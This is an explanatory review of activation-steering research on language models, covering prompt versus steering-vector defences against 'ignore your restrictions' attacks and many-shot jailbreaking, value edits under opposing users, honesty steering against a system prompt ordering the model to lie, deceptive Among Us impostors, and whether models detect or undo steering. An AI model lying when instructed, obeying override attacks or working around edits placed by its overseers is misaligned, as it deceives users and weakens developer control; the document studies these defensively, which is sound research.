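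A good fit doesn't prove that examples and steering act on the same internal state. If they did, we might expect a steering vector computed after many examples to resemble one computed without any. In an exploratory test on psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B, adding a single example made the two much less similar. The vectors computed with examples also had weaker effects after rescaling to equal length. Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for this, so it's safest to treat the formula as a summary of behaviour.

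### When the text tells the model to ignore its restrictions

Examples are a slow way to override a restriction, and an adversarial user can instead tell the model to disregard it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 formatting rules, such as using emojis, writing only in Spanish or writing in all capitals. They tried to stop the model from following each rule even when the user asked it to.

They compared two defences. One was a system prompt telling the model to avoid the format, placed either before or after the user's request. The other was a steering vector for the format, applied with a negative strength. They trained some vectors in the ordinary way, to make text in the target format more likely, and others with their own method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which uses pairs of answers with and without the format. RePS trains the vector so that adding it raises the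 likelihood of the formatted answer relative to the normal one, and removing its direction from the activation does the reverse.

The table gives average scores for Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of ratings for avoiding the forbidden format, answering the request and writing fluently. In the columns without an attack, the user still asks for the forbidden format but doesn't tell the model to ignore restrictions.

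| Defence | 12B, no attack | 12B, attack | 27B, no attack | 27B, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the request | 0.769 | 0.427 | 0.774 | 0.275 |
| System prompt after the request | 0.815 | 0.171 | 0.815 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 1.041 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.700 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 1.104 | 0.870 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

Under attack, the RePS vector kept 79% of its score in the 12B model and 76% in the 27B model. The system prompt before the request kept 56% and 36%. These are shares of the raw score and can't be used as retention figures, because Wu and colleagues don't report how an undefended model scored under the same attack. They also chose the vectors' strengths using the test without an attack, which may slightly inflate the vectors' scores on that test.

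Wu and colleagues say the attack worked better on larger models because those models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The drop from 0.427 to 0.275 fits this explanation, and so does how quickly Llama-3.1-70B picked up personas from examples. But comparing a few model sizes under one kind of attack gives only weak evidence of a general trend.

Steering is not always the stronger defence. In a separate test of the 12B model, with ordinary topics and no instruction to ignore restrictions, the system prompt scored 1.297 and the RePS vector scored 1.035. Among the formatting rules, the vectors did well at suppressing emojis, exclamation marks and switches of language, but did badly with double line breaks and the past tense.

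Wu and colleagues suggest that the vectors learned more from formats that differ clearly from the model's usual output. Baseline bias may also have contributed. A chat model rarely answers an English question in Spanish, so an edit against Spanish reinforces its default behavior, whereas an edit against double line breaks opposes it.

A further test used up to 200 scripted exchanges that broke the rule, an approach known as many-shot jailbreaking. In the 12B model, the vector was a much better defense than a system prompt placed before the exchanges. The system prompt did about as well as the vector when it was placed after the user's request. One likely reason placement mattered is that 200 exchanges dilute the effect of a prompt at the start. However, with the later placement, the models often repeated the system prompt in their replies.

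In the single-message attack, placing the system prompt after the request made it a weaker defence, possibly because the attack warned the model against restrictions that came later. So the best place for a written defence depends on what the attacker expects. A steering vector isn't part of the text, so the attacker can't refer to it by its position.

### Does this fit the additive formula?

If the effects on the log-odds were additive, an attack would shift them by the same amount whether the restriction came from a prompt or a vector. A prompt and a vector that started out equally strong should then fail at the same attack strength. The prompted models lost more under attack, which seems to contradict this, but they may have started with a smaller margin.

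Suppose a model produces the forbidden format 2% of the time with a prompt and 0.1% of the time with a vector. Both methods look nearly perfect, but their failure rates differ by 3 in log-odds. An attack that adds 5 to the log-odds would raise the prompt's failure rate to 75% and the vector's to 13%. The vectors started with higher scores on the formatting rules, so a larger initial margin could explain at least part of their advantage.

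This explanation fits the two placements of the system prompt less well. The later placement scored slightly higher without an attack at both model sizes, but under attack it scored less than half as much as the earlier one. If the attack had added the same amount in both cases, the later placement should normally have stayed ahead. An average over 20 different rules could hide exceptions, but the more natural explanation is that the attack weakened the written restriction itself.

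We can write this by giving the restriction a weight k, with R for its effect on the log-odds and E for the direct effect of the attack:

log-odds of the forbidden format = b + a·m − kR + E

A successful instruction to ignore the restriction moves k from 1 towards 0 and may also add E, but it does not change the steering term a·m. On this account, the additive formula describes how steering combines with examples but not how one piece of text can cancel another.

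The many-shot result doesn't contradict the formula either. The vector held up well against as many as 200 opposing exchanges, but its crossover point may have been higher than that. Wu and colleagues applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the reply, so most of the exchanges entered the cache unedited. Applying it only at the end of the context was apparently enough to compete with them.

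Wang and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison by turning safety prompts into steering vectors. Each vector was the difference between the model's activations with and without the prompt. Against the same kinds of adversarial prompts, these vectors protected the model better than the prompts they came from. This supports the idea that an instruction is harder to override when it is outside the text. But researchers can adjust a vector's strength and not a prompt's, so the vectors may have worked better because they were stronger.

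They also found that the steered model paid more attention to the harmful part of the request than the prompted model did. They suggest that many adversarial prompts work by drawing attention away from that part. If steering prevents this, it changes how much the opposing text counts as well as adding a constant to the log-odds, and γ would depend on m. An edit could then last longer than its effect in a short test suggests, or less long if the push drew attention towards the opposing text.

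## What happens when the user keeps pulling the other way?

When a user pushes against an edit for a whole conversation, the model usually ends up favouring whichever value it favoured before the edit. Liscio and colleagues found this in the most thorough test so far. System prompts often lost their effect while the text stayed fluent. Steering vectors tended to lose less of their effect, but in some directions they made the assistant repeat itself. A second experiment, on honesty and compassion, showed a milder form of the same trade-off. The first study edited values and the second edited traits, so neither edited a goal in the strict sense.

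### The conversations

In the first study, Gemma-4-31B played the user, and Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B played the assistant. Each of the ten scenarios began with a fixed message asking for help with a decision. Five set self-direction against security, for example whether to leave a stable job for freer but less predictable work. The other five set universalism against power, for example whether to spend a limited budget on one's own department or on something that benefits the whole organisation. A sensible adviser could take either side, so the edit never required the model to do anything it had learned to refuse.

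In three of the seven conditions, nobody steered the assistant, and the user either had no instructions about values, pushed for one value, or pushed for the other. In the other four, the assistant and the user each pushed for one of the two values, so they agreed in two conditions and disagreed in two.

Liscio and colleagues steered the assistant with a system prompt, with CAA, or with a version of either that adapts during the conversation. They repeated every combination with five random seeds, for a total of 2,850 ten-turn conversations.

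### Reading values from the transcript

To measure which value the assistant was expressing, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activation h and computes

s = Wh + b

Here, s contains a score for each of the ten basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The training data were about 67,000 short texts with value labels.

After each reply, the researchers ran the transcript through the model again without the steering vector and applied the probe to the activation at the last token. The vector could then affect the score only through the text it had helped to produce. Reading the probe with the vector on would be circular, because steering adds αv to the activation and so changes the scores by αWv before the model has written a word. This direct effect could be large, since the vector and the probe came from the same labelled texts.

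This doesn't completely separate the assistant's influence from the user's, because the last token's activation depends on the whole conversation. A user who talks about freedom for ten turns might raise the self-direction score even if the assistant's advice stays the same.

The alignment score at turn t is the difference between two standardised probe scores:

A_t = z_t(favoured value) − z_t(other value)

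The favoured value is the one the unedited models lean towards. The researchers used these scores to calculate the average over all ten turns and the drift, A₁₀ − A₁. Positive drift means the conversation moved towards the favoured value.

### The favoured side usually wins

Without steering, all three models leaned towards universalism over power and towards self-direction over security. In 39 of the 48 cases where the user and the edit disagreed, the average score fell on the side the models favoured without steering. Each case is one combination of model, trade-off, steering method and direction of disagreement.

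The edit pushed towards the favoured side in exactly half of the 48 cases, so that side would have won 24 if either the edit or the user had always won. The result therefore points to baseline bias rather than an advantage for either role. The nine exceptions were spread across the steering methods.

A stronger bias also seemed to have more effect on the outcome. All three models leaned further towards self-direction than towards universalism, and the favoured value prevailed most clearly in the self-direction trade-off. Against an unsteered assistant, a user who pushed for power could shift the average to favour power, but a user who pushed for security could not shift it to favour security. The additive model of evidence would predict this if its baseline term were larger for self-direction. With only two trade-offs, though, something else about the scenarios could explain the difference.

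"Winning" is a crude measure. A score of zero means that the text leans equally towards both values compared with the probe's training texts, so zero isn't necessarily neutral for career advice. If the unedited model scores 1.0 and an edit lowers that to 0.2, the edit has had a large effect, but the favoured side still wins. The count of 39 shows which value dominated the conversation, but it is weak evidence of how much of the edit survived.

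### Early success can fade

Averaging the score over ten turns can hide a rapid decline. In one condition, a system prompt steered Qwen towards self-direction while the user pushed for security. The score started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The average was still positive, so by that measure the system prompt had more influence than the user. If the later turns averaged 0.25, the first turn would account for almost half of the ten-turn average. In the same condition, Llama-70B declined more gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

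In this example, the prompt pushed in the same direction as the model's bias. When a prompt pushed against the bias, its effect often reversed, sometimes even when the user pushed the same way as the prompt. For example, when both the user and the system prompt pushed Llama-8B towards power, the assistant moved that way for three or four turns, then turned back and was on the universalism side by turn seven. The adaptive prompt kept the score on the power side throughout. With the two vector methods, the score drifted back towards zero without a lasting reversal.

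The hardest test for an edit is a user who pulls towards the favoured value while the edit pushes away from it. The table shows the drift in that situation, the drift of an unsteered assistant facing the same kind of user, and coherence scores out of 100 from a judge model.

| Model and favoured value | Drift, unsteered | Drift, system prompt | Drift, CAA | Coherence, unsteered | Coherence, CAA |
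|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, universalism | 1.09 | 1.30 | −0.14 | 83.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, universalism | 1.04 | 1.44 | 0.91 | 92.9 | 88.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, universalism | 0.80 | 1.53 | 0.35 | 92.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, self-direction | −0.70 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 82.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-direction | 0.44 | 1.56 | −0.28 | 92.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, self-direction | 0.56 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 92.9 | 77.8 |

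In the first row, Qwen drifted 1.09 towards universalism without steering, 1.30 with a system prompt and −0.14 with CAA, with the same kind of user in each case. Most of the 1.30 would therefore have happened without the prompt. The prompt's effect shrank by only 0.21 (1.30 − 1.09), while CAA's effect grew by 1.23 (1.09 − (−0.14)).

The 0.21 difference could easily be noise. Qwen's score moved by about 1.0 from one turn to the next even without steering. If all of that movement is random, the difference between two average drifts, each from 25 conversations, has a standard error of nearly 0.4.

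The same subtraction gives a clearer result across all six rows. The prompt's effect shrank in every row, by between 0.21 and 1.12. CAA's effect shrank only for Qwen on self-direction and grew in the other five rows, though by just 0.06 in one of them.

### Why a smaller drift is not better control

CAA's two largest gains came in conversations where the text had broken down. In the first row, CAA scored 54.7 for coherence, compared with 81.7 for the system prompt. On average, 46% of the sentences in each CAA reply closely matched a sentence from an earlier turn, compared with 9% for the prompt. For Llama-8B on self-direction, where CAA's effect grew by 0.72, coherence was 28.4.

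The conversations with the steadiest probe scores in the experiment were the ones that had stopped making sense, because a model stuck in a loop produces nearly the same text every turn and so gets nearly the same score. In the four conditions where CAA made Llama-8B collapse, the score changed by only 0.13 to 0.20 from one turn to the next, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods in the same conditions.

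Measured drift can be misleading. In one conversation, the researchers used CAA to steer Llama-70B towards security while the user was drawn to leaving a stable job. The first reply was sensible and scored +0.87. By the fifth turn, the assistant was repeating "lack of" over and over, but the score was again +0.87, so the drift between the two turns was zero.

Counting reused sentences can also miss this. In the condition that produced that conversation, 3% of sentences counted as reused, compared with 2% without steering. A phrase that repeats within one very long sentence may not match any sentence from an earlier turn.

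The fairest comparison between the prompt and the vector comes from the two Llama models on universalism against power, where CAA's coherence stayed within about six points of the unsteered score. CAA's effect grew by 0.13 in the smaller model and 0.45 in the larger, while the prompt's effect shrank by 0.40 and 0.73. This is some evidence that a vector's effect lasts better than a prompt's, even when the text remains mostly fluent. But drift doesn't show how large the effect was at the start, and a vector too weak to change anything would drift exactly as the unsteered model does.

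A model's baseline bias doesn't predict which steering direction will make its text incoherent. Steering towards security damaged the text in all three models, which fits the idea that steering against a bias is harder. But on the trade-off between power and universalism, Qwen became incoherent when steered towards power, while both Llama models became incoherent when steered towards universalism, the value they already favoured. With CAA, Llama-8B scored 23 to 25 for coherence when steered towards universalism and 85 to 88 when steered towards power.

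Increasing the vector's strength didn't help. When both the user and the vector pushed Llama-8B towards security, coherence fell from 90.3 at a strength of 3 to 28.5 at 4 and 11.6 at 5. Average alignment barely changed between strengths 4 and 5, from −0.33 to −0.35. Liscio and colleagues used a strength of 4 for both Llama models in the main tests because it was the lowest they tried that had a clear effect. For this model and direction, the range between having little effect and making the text incoherent was very narrow.

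Looping is also the easier failure to notice, because anyone who reads the reply can see that something has gone wrong. When a prompted assistant goes back to recommending independence, it still writes well, so a reader who doesn't know which value it was supposed to favour has no reason to suspect anything.

### What the adaptive versions changed

The adaptive system prompt used a second model to rate each reply from −2 to 2 on the target value. A negative rating triggered a written reminder, with firmer wording when the rating was −2.

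These reminders worked well for the Llama models when the user disagreed with the edit. In the four Llama rows of the table, drift fell from 1.44 to 0.71, from 1.53 to 0.50, from 1.56 to 0.98 and from 1.35 to 0.30, and the text stayed as coherent. The reminders made almost no difference to Qwen on universalism against power, where drift went from 1.30 to 1.29. They also did little to stop the Llama models from drifting towards self-direction when the user and the prompt both pushed for security. Liscio and colleagues conclude that adaptive prompting was no better than ordinary prompting on that trade-off, which seems too pessimistic for the conversations where the user disagreed with the edit.

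The adaptive version of CAA weakens the push when the activation already points towards the target value:

α′ = α · σ(−h·v)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If h points strongly along v, the strength falls towards zero, and if h points the other way, the strength approaches α.

This often made the text much more coherent, but it also increased drift. For Qwen in the first row of the table, coherence rose from 54.7 to 82.5, almost the unsteered level, while drift rose from −0.14 to 0.97, close to the unsteered model's 1.09. The softer push therefore lost almost all of CAA's apparent gain in holding the value. The adaptive version helped less where CAA had done the most damage. For Qwen steered towards security against a user who wanted self-direction, coherence rose only from 21.5 to 35.2.

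### How much the results can bear

The simulated user was a single model instructed to lean towards one value, and it seems to have done so quite gently. In a published sample where it favours security, it worries about health insurance and retirement contributions and asks for advice, but never says the assistant's reasoning is wrong. A real user might push harder, for example by rebutting the assistant's points one by one, or might lose interest after three turns.

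The probe is only moderately accurate. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84 for each model, so it ranks a text that expresses a value above one that doesn't about five times out of six. Of the four values in the scenarios, it did worst on power, where its ranking had a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.30 with the labelled ranking, so the results for universalism against power are less certain. Nobody checked the probe's scores on these conversations against human judgement. In one sample, it gave a score of 1.38 towards self-direction to a Llama-70B reply that endorsed the user's suggestion of a part-time role that would keep some job security.

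A_t is a difference, so it can rise when the favoured value becomes stronger or when the other one becomes weaker. The drift depends on just two turns, so if an edit has an unusually large effect on the first reply and then settles at a smaller but steady level, the drift looks like a continuing decline.

The choice of layer may also have put CAA at a disadvantage, since a layer where a value is easy to read isn't necessarily a good place to change it. The probe worked best at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-8B and at layer 76 of 80 in Llama-70B. The paper suggests, but doesn't quite state, that the researchers also steered at those layers. If they did, the vector could affect only the last few layers of the network.

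### Honesty under a standing order to lie

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report a milder outcome in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. The opposing pressure was a system prompt that told Llama-3.3-70B to lie or to treat the user coldly. They steered the model back towards honesty or compassion, the traits it would normally show.

They compared three methods. Write v̂ for the steering direction with its length set to one, and ρ for how far an activation already points along it. A classifier sets a boundary m between activations from honest replies and activations from dishonest ones. The methods are then:

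- fixed steering: h′ = h + αv, for every token
- target steering: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, only if ρ < m
- mirror steering: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂, only if ρ < m

Target steering moves a dishonest-looking activation to a set point s on the honest side of the boundary. Mirror steering reflects it across the boundary when α is 1, and moves it further when α is larger. Suppose the boundary is at 0, s is 5 and an activation is at −3. Target steering moves it to 5, and mirror steering with α = 1 moves it to 3. Both leave an activation at 2 unchanged because it is already on the honest side, while fixed steering pushes it further from the boundary.

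Herbster and colleagues tested honesty in 20 five-turn conversations in which the user made a different false claim each turn. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100. With all three steering methods, honesty rose over the conversation and reached about 70 by the end. Without steering, the lying model's score stayed below 8. Coherence remained above 90.

The unsteered model did not become more honest as the conversation grew, so a weakening of the instruction to lie probably doesn't explain why the steered model did. The steered model's earlier honest replies may have served as examples for the later ones, and the effect of steered tokens in the cache may have built up. Or the later claims may have been easier to correct.

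In the compassion test, a copy of the same model played a distressed person over ten turns, again in 20 conversations. The table gives approximate scores from the first turn to the last. The first row is for an unsteered model prompted to be compassionate.

| Method | Compassion | Coherence | Sentences reused by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate prompt, no steering | 80 → 75 | above 85 | 45% |
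| Fixed steering | 79 → 75 | 90 → 70 | 85% |
| Target steering | 75 → 75 | above 85 | 60% |
| Mirror steering | 70 → 55 | above 85 | 40% |

Fixed steering kept the trait but made the model repeat itself more. Mirror steering avoided the extra repetition, but the trait faded. Target steering did better than this trade-off would suggest, since compassion didn't fall and the text stayed coherent, although it was still more repetitive than the unsteered model's. Some repetition is normal here because sympathetic replies tend to resemble each other and each turn adds sentences that later ones can match.

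On single replies, the model with the cold prompt and no steering scored about 25 for compassion. If it stayed at that level for ten turns, fixed steering would have retained 93% of its effect, target steering 100% and mirror steering 67%, even with the cold prompt in place throughout.

### Steering how the model reads the opposing text

A revised version of the paper shows that the effect of steering depends heavily on which tokens are steered. On single replies, the model scored 93 for honesty with an honest prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. With the dishonest prompt, fixed steering raised the score to 75 when it applied to every token, including those in the prompt, which closed 74% of the gap. Steering only the reply's tokens raised the score to 38, which closed 20%. The difference was smaller for compassion, where steering every token closed 95% of the gap and steering only the reply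 closed 66%.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, much of the protection comes from changing how the model processes the opposing text. An edit applied only to the assistant's replies would leave the user's messages unedited in the cache, so it should hold up less well against that user.

The revision also shows that steering can do damage that coherence scores don't measure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's accuracy was 82.2% without steering. Steering towards honesty lowered it by about 13 points with the fixed method, 16 with target steering and 3 with mirror steering. Target steering lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy by less than one point, so the damage depends on the model as well as the method.

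That matters for the most interesting test in the revision, which put honesty in conflict with winning. In a version of the game *Among Us*, language models play crewmates and hidden impostors, and the impostors need to deceive the others to win. Steering Llama's impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute this to honesty because they say neither method measurably reduced ability, but their own MMLU result contradicts that for target steering. Impostors under target steering might have lost because they played badly rather than because they were honest, so the 80% from mirror steering is the safer number.

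### Where the two studies differ

Both studies found that a constant push tends to maintain the edited behaviour but degrade the text, while a more selective push restores much of the text's quality but may let the behaviour weaken. Both failures can occur even when the user doesn't resist. Xenos and colleagues saw the effect of prompts fade and CAA break down over 20 turns of neutral follow-ups. A contrary user adds a steady pull that can work with the model's bias or against it.

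The studies found different amounts of damage to coherence. Average coherence was between 63 and 68 in the two Llama-70B conditions where CAA broke down most, and below 30 in several conditions with the smaller models. With Herbster and colleagues' fixed steering, coherence fell to 70 only at the end of the compassion test and stayed above 90 in the honesty test.

Part of the reason may be that these models are honest and compassionate by default, so the edit only had to overcome an instruction and restore their usual behaviour. In the values study, half of the edits pushed against the default. But the models' defaults can't be the whole explanation, because both Llama models broke down when Liscio and colleagues steered them towards universalism, a value the models already favoured.

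Herbster and colleagues also chose their settings more carefully. They searched across layers and found the strongest effects at layers 23 to 32 of 80, far from layer 76. They accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence on single replies. They made their vectors from the model's own answers under contrasting prompts, while the value vectors came from existing collections of labelled text. Any of these choices could have made the steering less destructive.

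The pressure also differed from a user's, because a system prompt appears once, at the start, whereas a user can push in every message and respond to what the assistant has just said. Nobody has yet tested Herbster and colleagues' methods against a user who does this, or used them to push a model away from its default.

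## Does a steered model correct itself as it writes and reasons?

Steered models occasionally correct themselves. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B successfully returned to the user's question in 3.8% of its answers while the steering was still on, whereas four smaller models almost never did. The off-topic text alone seems to be enough to trigger these returns. It's less clear whether models correct themselves during long reasoning, because the longest test used an edit that suppressed doubt, and a model that never doubts its work is less likely to correct it.

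The edits here targeted topics, a model's habit of checking its work, its readiness to reason step by step, and whether it uses a particular step in its reasoning. None of them changed a goal, or even a value.

### Restarting in the middle of an answer

McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as explaining how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. While a model answered, they boosted one sparse autoencoder latent that the request would not normally activate. Where the latents had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because models struggle to recognise steering toward an abstract concept as abnormal.

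The same steering strength can barely affect the model with one latent and ruin its answers with another. The researchers therefore tuned the strength for each latent until the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100, compared with about 91 for unsteered answers. A judge model divided each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, for example with "let me try again". It scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the injected topic. A restart counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

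When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and 3.8% of answers contained a successful restart. For Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma-2 models (2B, 9B and 27B), successful restarts made up less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar success rate of 3.6%, but that is only about ten of 278 answers.

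When the model was steered with the body-position latent on the probability question, its first attempt scored 0 and its second scored 75. The second attempt brought in Snell's law, which belongs to optics, so the steering was still having some effect after the model had returned to the question.

The 3.8% is a share of all answers, including those that never went wrong. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If the on-topic ones score about 90 and the derailed ones about 5, the actual average of 26 means roughly three-quarters derailed, and successful restarts would make up about 5% of those.

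The definition of success is generous, since a rise in score from 0 to 10 counts. But the judge did not count answers that drifted back to the question without announcing it, so the true rate of recovery could be well above 3.8%. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but it was too unreliable to use. Answers it scored 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 from a human rater.

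Restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths. Weak steering leaves little to correct, and very strong steering makes the text too repetitive for the model to recover. In a test of ten strengths, successful restarts peaked at 1.0% of answers, at a strength slightly below the calibrated level. The rate was lower in this test because every latent got the same strength. With about 226 answers at each strength, the peak amounts to about two answers, which is too few to locate it precisely.

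### What triggers a restart

The model might restart because it detects the steering vector, or just because the text it has already written is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own answer.

The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. (The steered model's rate is below the usual 7.4% because the test left out questions where the model had corrected itself early.) Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and active steering seems to make one less likely. Steering also makes a restart less likely to improve the answer. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts did so, compared with about half of the steered model's.

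The other experiments on Llama-3.3-70B changed how often the model restarted but had little effect on how often a restart worked. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers with a successful restart | Share of restarts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Steering, with a prompt to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
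| Steering, 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Steering, 26 random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The self-monitoring prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic. This worked better than naming the injected latent and telling the model to ignore it. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the prompt may just make phrases like "wait" more likely. But successful restarts nearly quadrupled too, so many of the extra restarts did improve the answer. Any user can add such a prompt, so an edit can look stable in ordinary use and still be easy to disrupt.

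The researchers chose the 26 latents by finding those whose activity differed between questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to something else. Removing these latents cut restarts by a quarter, while removing random latents that were equally active did not. The 26 latents therefore contribute to restarts, but three-quarters of restarts still happened without them.

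They also don't seem to simply detect off-topic text. About half were at least as active when the text was on topic, and removing either group reduced restarts by a similar amount. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 cut the answers with a restart from about 23 to about 14, out of nearly 240 in each condition. This supports the main result, but the numbers are small.

Training could also make a model restart more often. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers in which a model wanders off topic, admits the mistake and starts again. They trained it only on the admission and the correction, so it wouldn't learn to wander. The more of these examples they used, the more often the steered model restarted. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same, so the number of successful restarts rose only because the model restarted more often.

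The model may have learned to write "wait" without learning how to recover. Or ongoing steering may limit how good the second attempt can be, however the model is trained. The high success rate of the unsteered copy makes this plausible. The model was never steered during training, and training it that way might have taught it to work against the steering.

### Staying on topic after a restart

After a restart, steering still pushes every new token towards the injected topic just as strongly. The model may stay on the original topic simply because its latest sentences are about it. In the additive formula for steering and context, those sentences count as evidence against the injected topic.

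McKenzie and colleagues tested this using 447 successful restarts. In one condition, the steered model continued from a piece of clean, on-topic text as long as the model's own corrected passage. They compared the relevance of this continuation with that of the passage the model had actually written after restarting. With no helpful text to start from, the steered model scored 8.7. With the clean text it scored 30.4, and the model's own corrected passages scored 54.5. The share of the improvement that on-topic text can explain is

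(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) = 0.47

McKenzie and colleagues focus on explaining the other half. An explicit correction may be stronger context than an ordinary on-topic paragraph, or the restart may activate some process inside the network that counteracts the steering. Later layers can also compensate for a disturbance without any restart.

Part of the gap could come from how they chose the cases. They kept only restarts that had led to a better answer, so the 54.5 is an average over successes, while the continuations from clean text include failures. Generating several new continuations from each point of correction, and scoring them all, would remove the restarts' advantage. Until someone does that, the 47% is best read as a lower estimate of how much ordinary context explains.

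### Detecting steering without resisting it

Some models may be able to detect steering more directly. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) as evidence that models can sometimes detect an artificial change to their activations, and that this ability grows with scale. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, says that fine-tuning can make models aware of steering fairly easily, but it gives no results of its own.

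A model's performance on a test of detecting steering doesn't necessarily predict whether it will resist the steering. A model might correctly report that someone has injected the concept of bread and then go on writing about bread. Llama-3.3-70B could instead return to the question because the text looks wrong, without any information about the cause.

There is also anecdotal evidence that a widely used model briefly reverted to normal behavior. Anthropic once released a version of Claude with a strongly boosted latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. A commenter on the same post recalls that it would often start talking about other things, sometimes for a while, before returning to the bridge.

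### How long reasoning could help or hurt an edit

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. This could strengthen an edit, because each steered sentence becomes context that supports the next one. It could also weaken the edit, because each time the model returns to the question, it has another chance to detect a mismatch with what it has written.

A small calculation shows how much depends on which effect dominates. If the model has a chance r of correcting itself at each paragraph, the edit survives n paragraphs with probability

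(1 − r)^n

If r, the chance that the model corrects itself in a given paragraph, stays at 1%, the edit survives 50 paragraphs 61% of the time and 500 paragraphs less than 1% of the time. If r instead starts at 1% but halves every 20 paragraphs as steered text accumulates, about three-quarters of edits survive however long the reasoning gets. A test that stops after a page can't distinguish the two cases.

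The unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.0% of cases after 500 characters of off-topic text, 13.5% after 1,100, 11.3% after 1,500 and 11.9% after 2,000. The restart rate didn't steadily rise or fall as the passages got longer. This is only weak evidence about r, because the model was unsteered and 2,000 characters is about a page.

### An edit that suppresses doubt

The most direct evidence on long reasoning comes from Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, who steered models to write fewer paragraphs that question their own work. His method relies on a pair of trained models. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. At points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to doubt itself, Vitenko changed the prediction in the description from doubt to carrying on with the solution. The difference between the two rebuilt activations, averaged over 35 such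 points, gave the steering vector N. He then added it at paragraph breaks:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

N has a length of one, so at α = 1 the push is as long as the activation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, this shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

To check whether the effect faded, Vitenko steered the model at every paragraph break on 120 questions, using a similar vector built from 297 reasoning traces. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Let me verify".

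| Paragraph | No steering | Steered | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| 6–10 | 41.8 | 0.4 | 40.2 |
| 11–15 | 39.0 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| 16–20 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 42.9 |
| 21–30 | 41.6 | 0.5 | 43.0 |
| 31–50 | 46.8 | 0.0 | 43.1 |

The effect shows no sign of fading. Measured in percentage points, it is 1.13 times as large in paragraphs 31–50 as in paragraphs 6–10. A modest decline could still be hidden, because the steered rate is already zero and an edit that is stronger than necessary can weaken without raising it. In a separate test on 400 problems, halving the strength reduced the share of doubt removed only from 90% to 83%.

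Vitenko also tested whether the edits build up in the key-value cache. He ran the text of 789 steered answers back through the model twice, with and without the vector. For tokens that didn't directly follow a steered paragraph break, 99.1% of the probabilities changed by no more than about a fifth, and the typical change was zero. That makes sense if the build-up depends on the share of attention that falls on steered tokens, because paragraph breaks are only 3–5% of all tokens. The test can't measure feedback through the text, since both runs used the text that steering had produced.

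Counting English words of doubt can miss reversion that takes another form. On competition problems, the steered 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers, and the count doesn't work on those. In one example, it still checked its result but used no word of doubt. When Vitenko blocked the English words instead of steering, the model went on checking the same problem in Chinese. This looks a little like the model reaching the same end by another route, though it's a single case.

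The bigger limitation is that this edit suppresses checking, and if long reasoning exposes an edit, it does so through checking. The edit may have lasted for 50 paragraphs partly because it removed the process that could have undone it. An edit that makes a model favour security or talk about bread would not suppress checking.

Even without steering, most episodes in which a model doubts its work don't change whether its answer is right. In 1,000 unsteered answers to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of these episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41%, the answer was right before and after, and in most of the rest it stayed wrong. A model can therefore recheck its work many times without fixing an initial mistake.

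A model can also correct itself without visible doubt. In another test, Vitenko let the model think until its answer had stayed the same four times in a row. When it then had to stop thinking and write its answer, it was right 49.4% of the time. When it could keep thinking, accuracy was 53.2% without steering and 53.0% with steering against doubt. The uncertainty is about three points either way, so steering may have made a real difference, but the steered model apparently still made some of these later corrections.

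A more informative experiment would edit a topic or value while also steering the model towards doubt. Subtracting N at a quarter of the usual strength nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs, with little measured change in accuracy. If more checking exposes edits, the edited topic or value should revert sooner.

### One push at the first token

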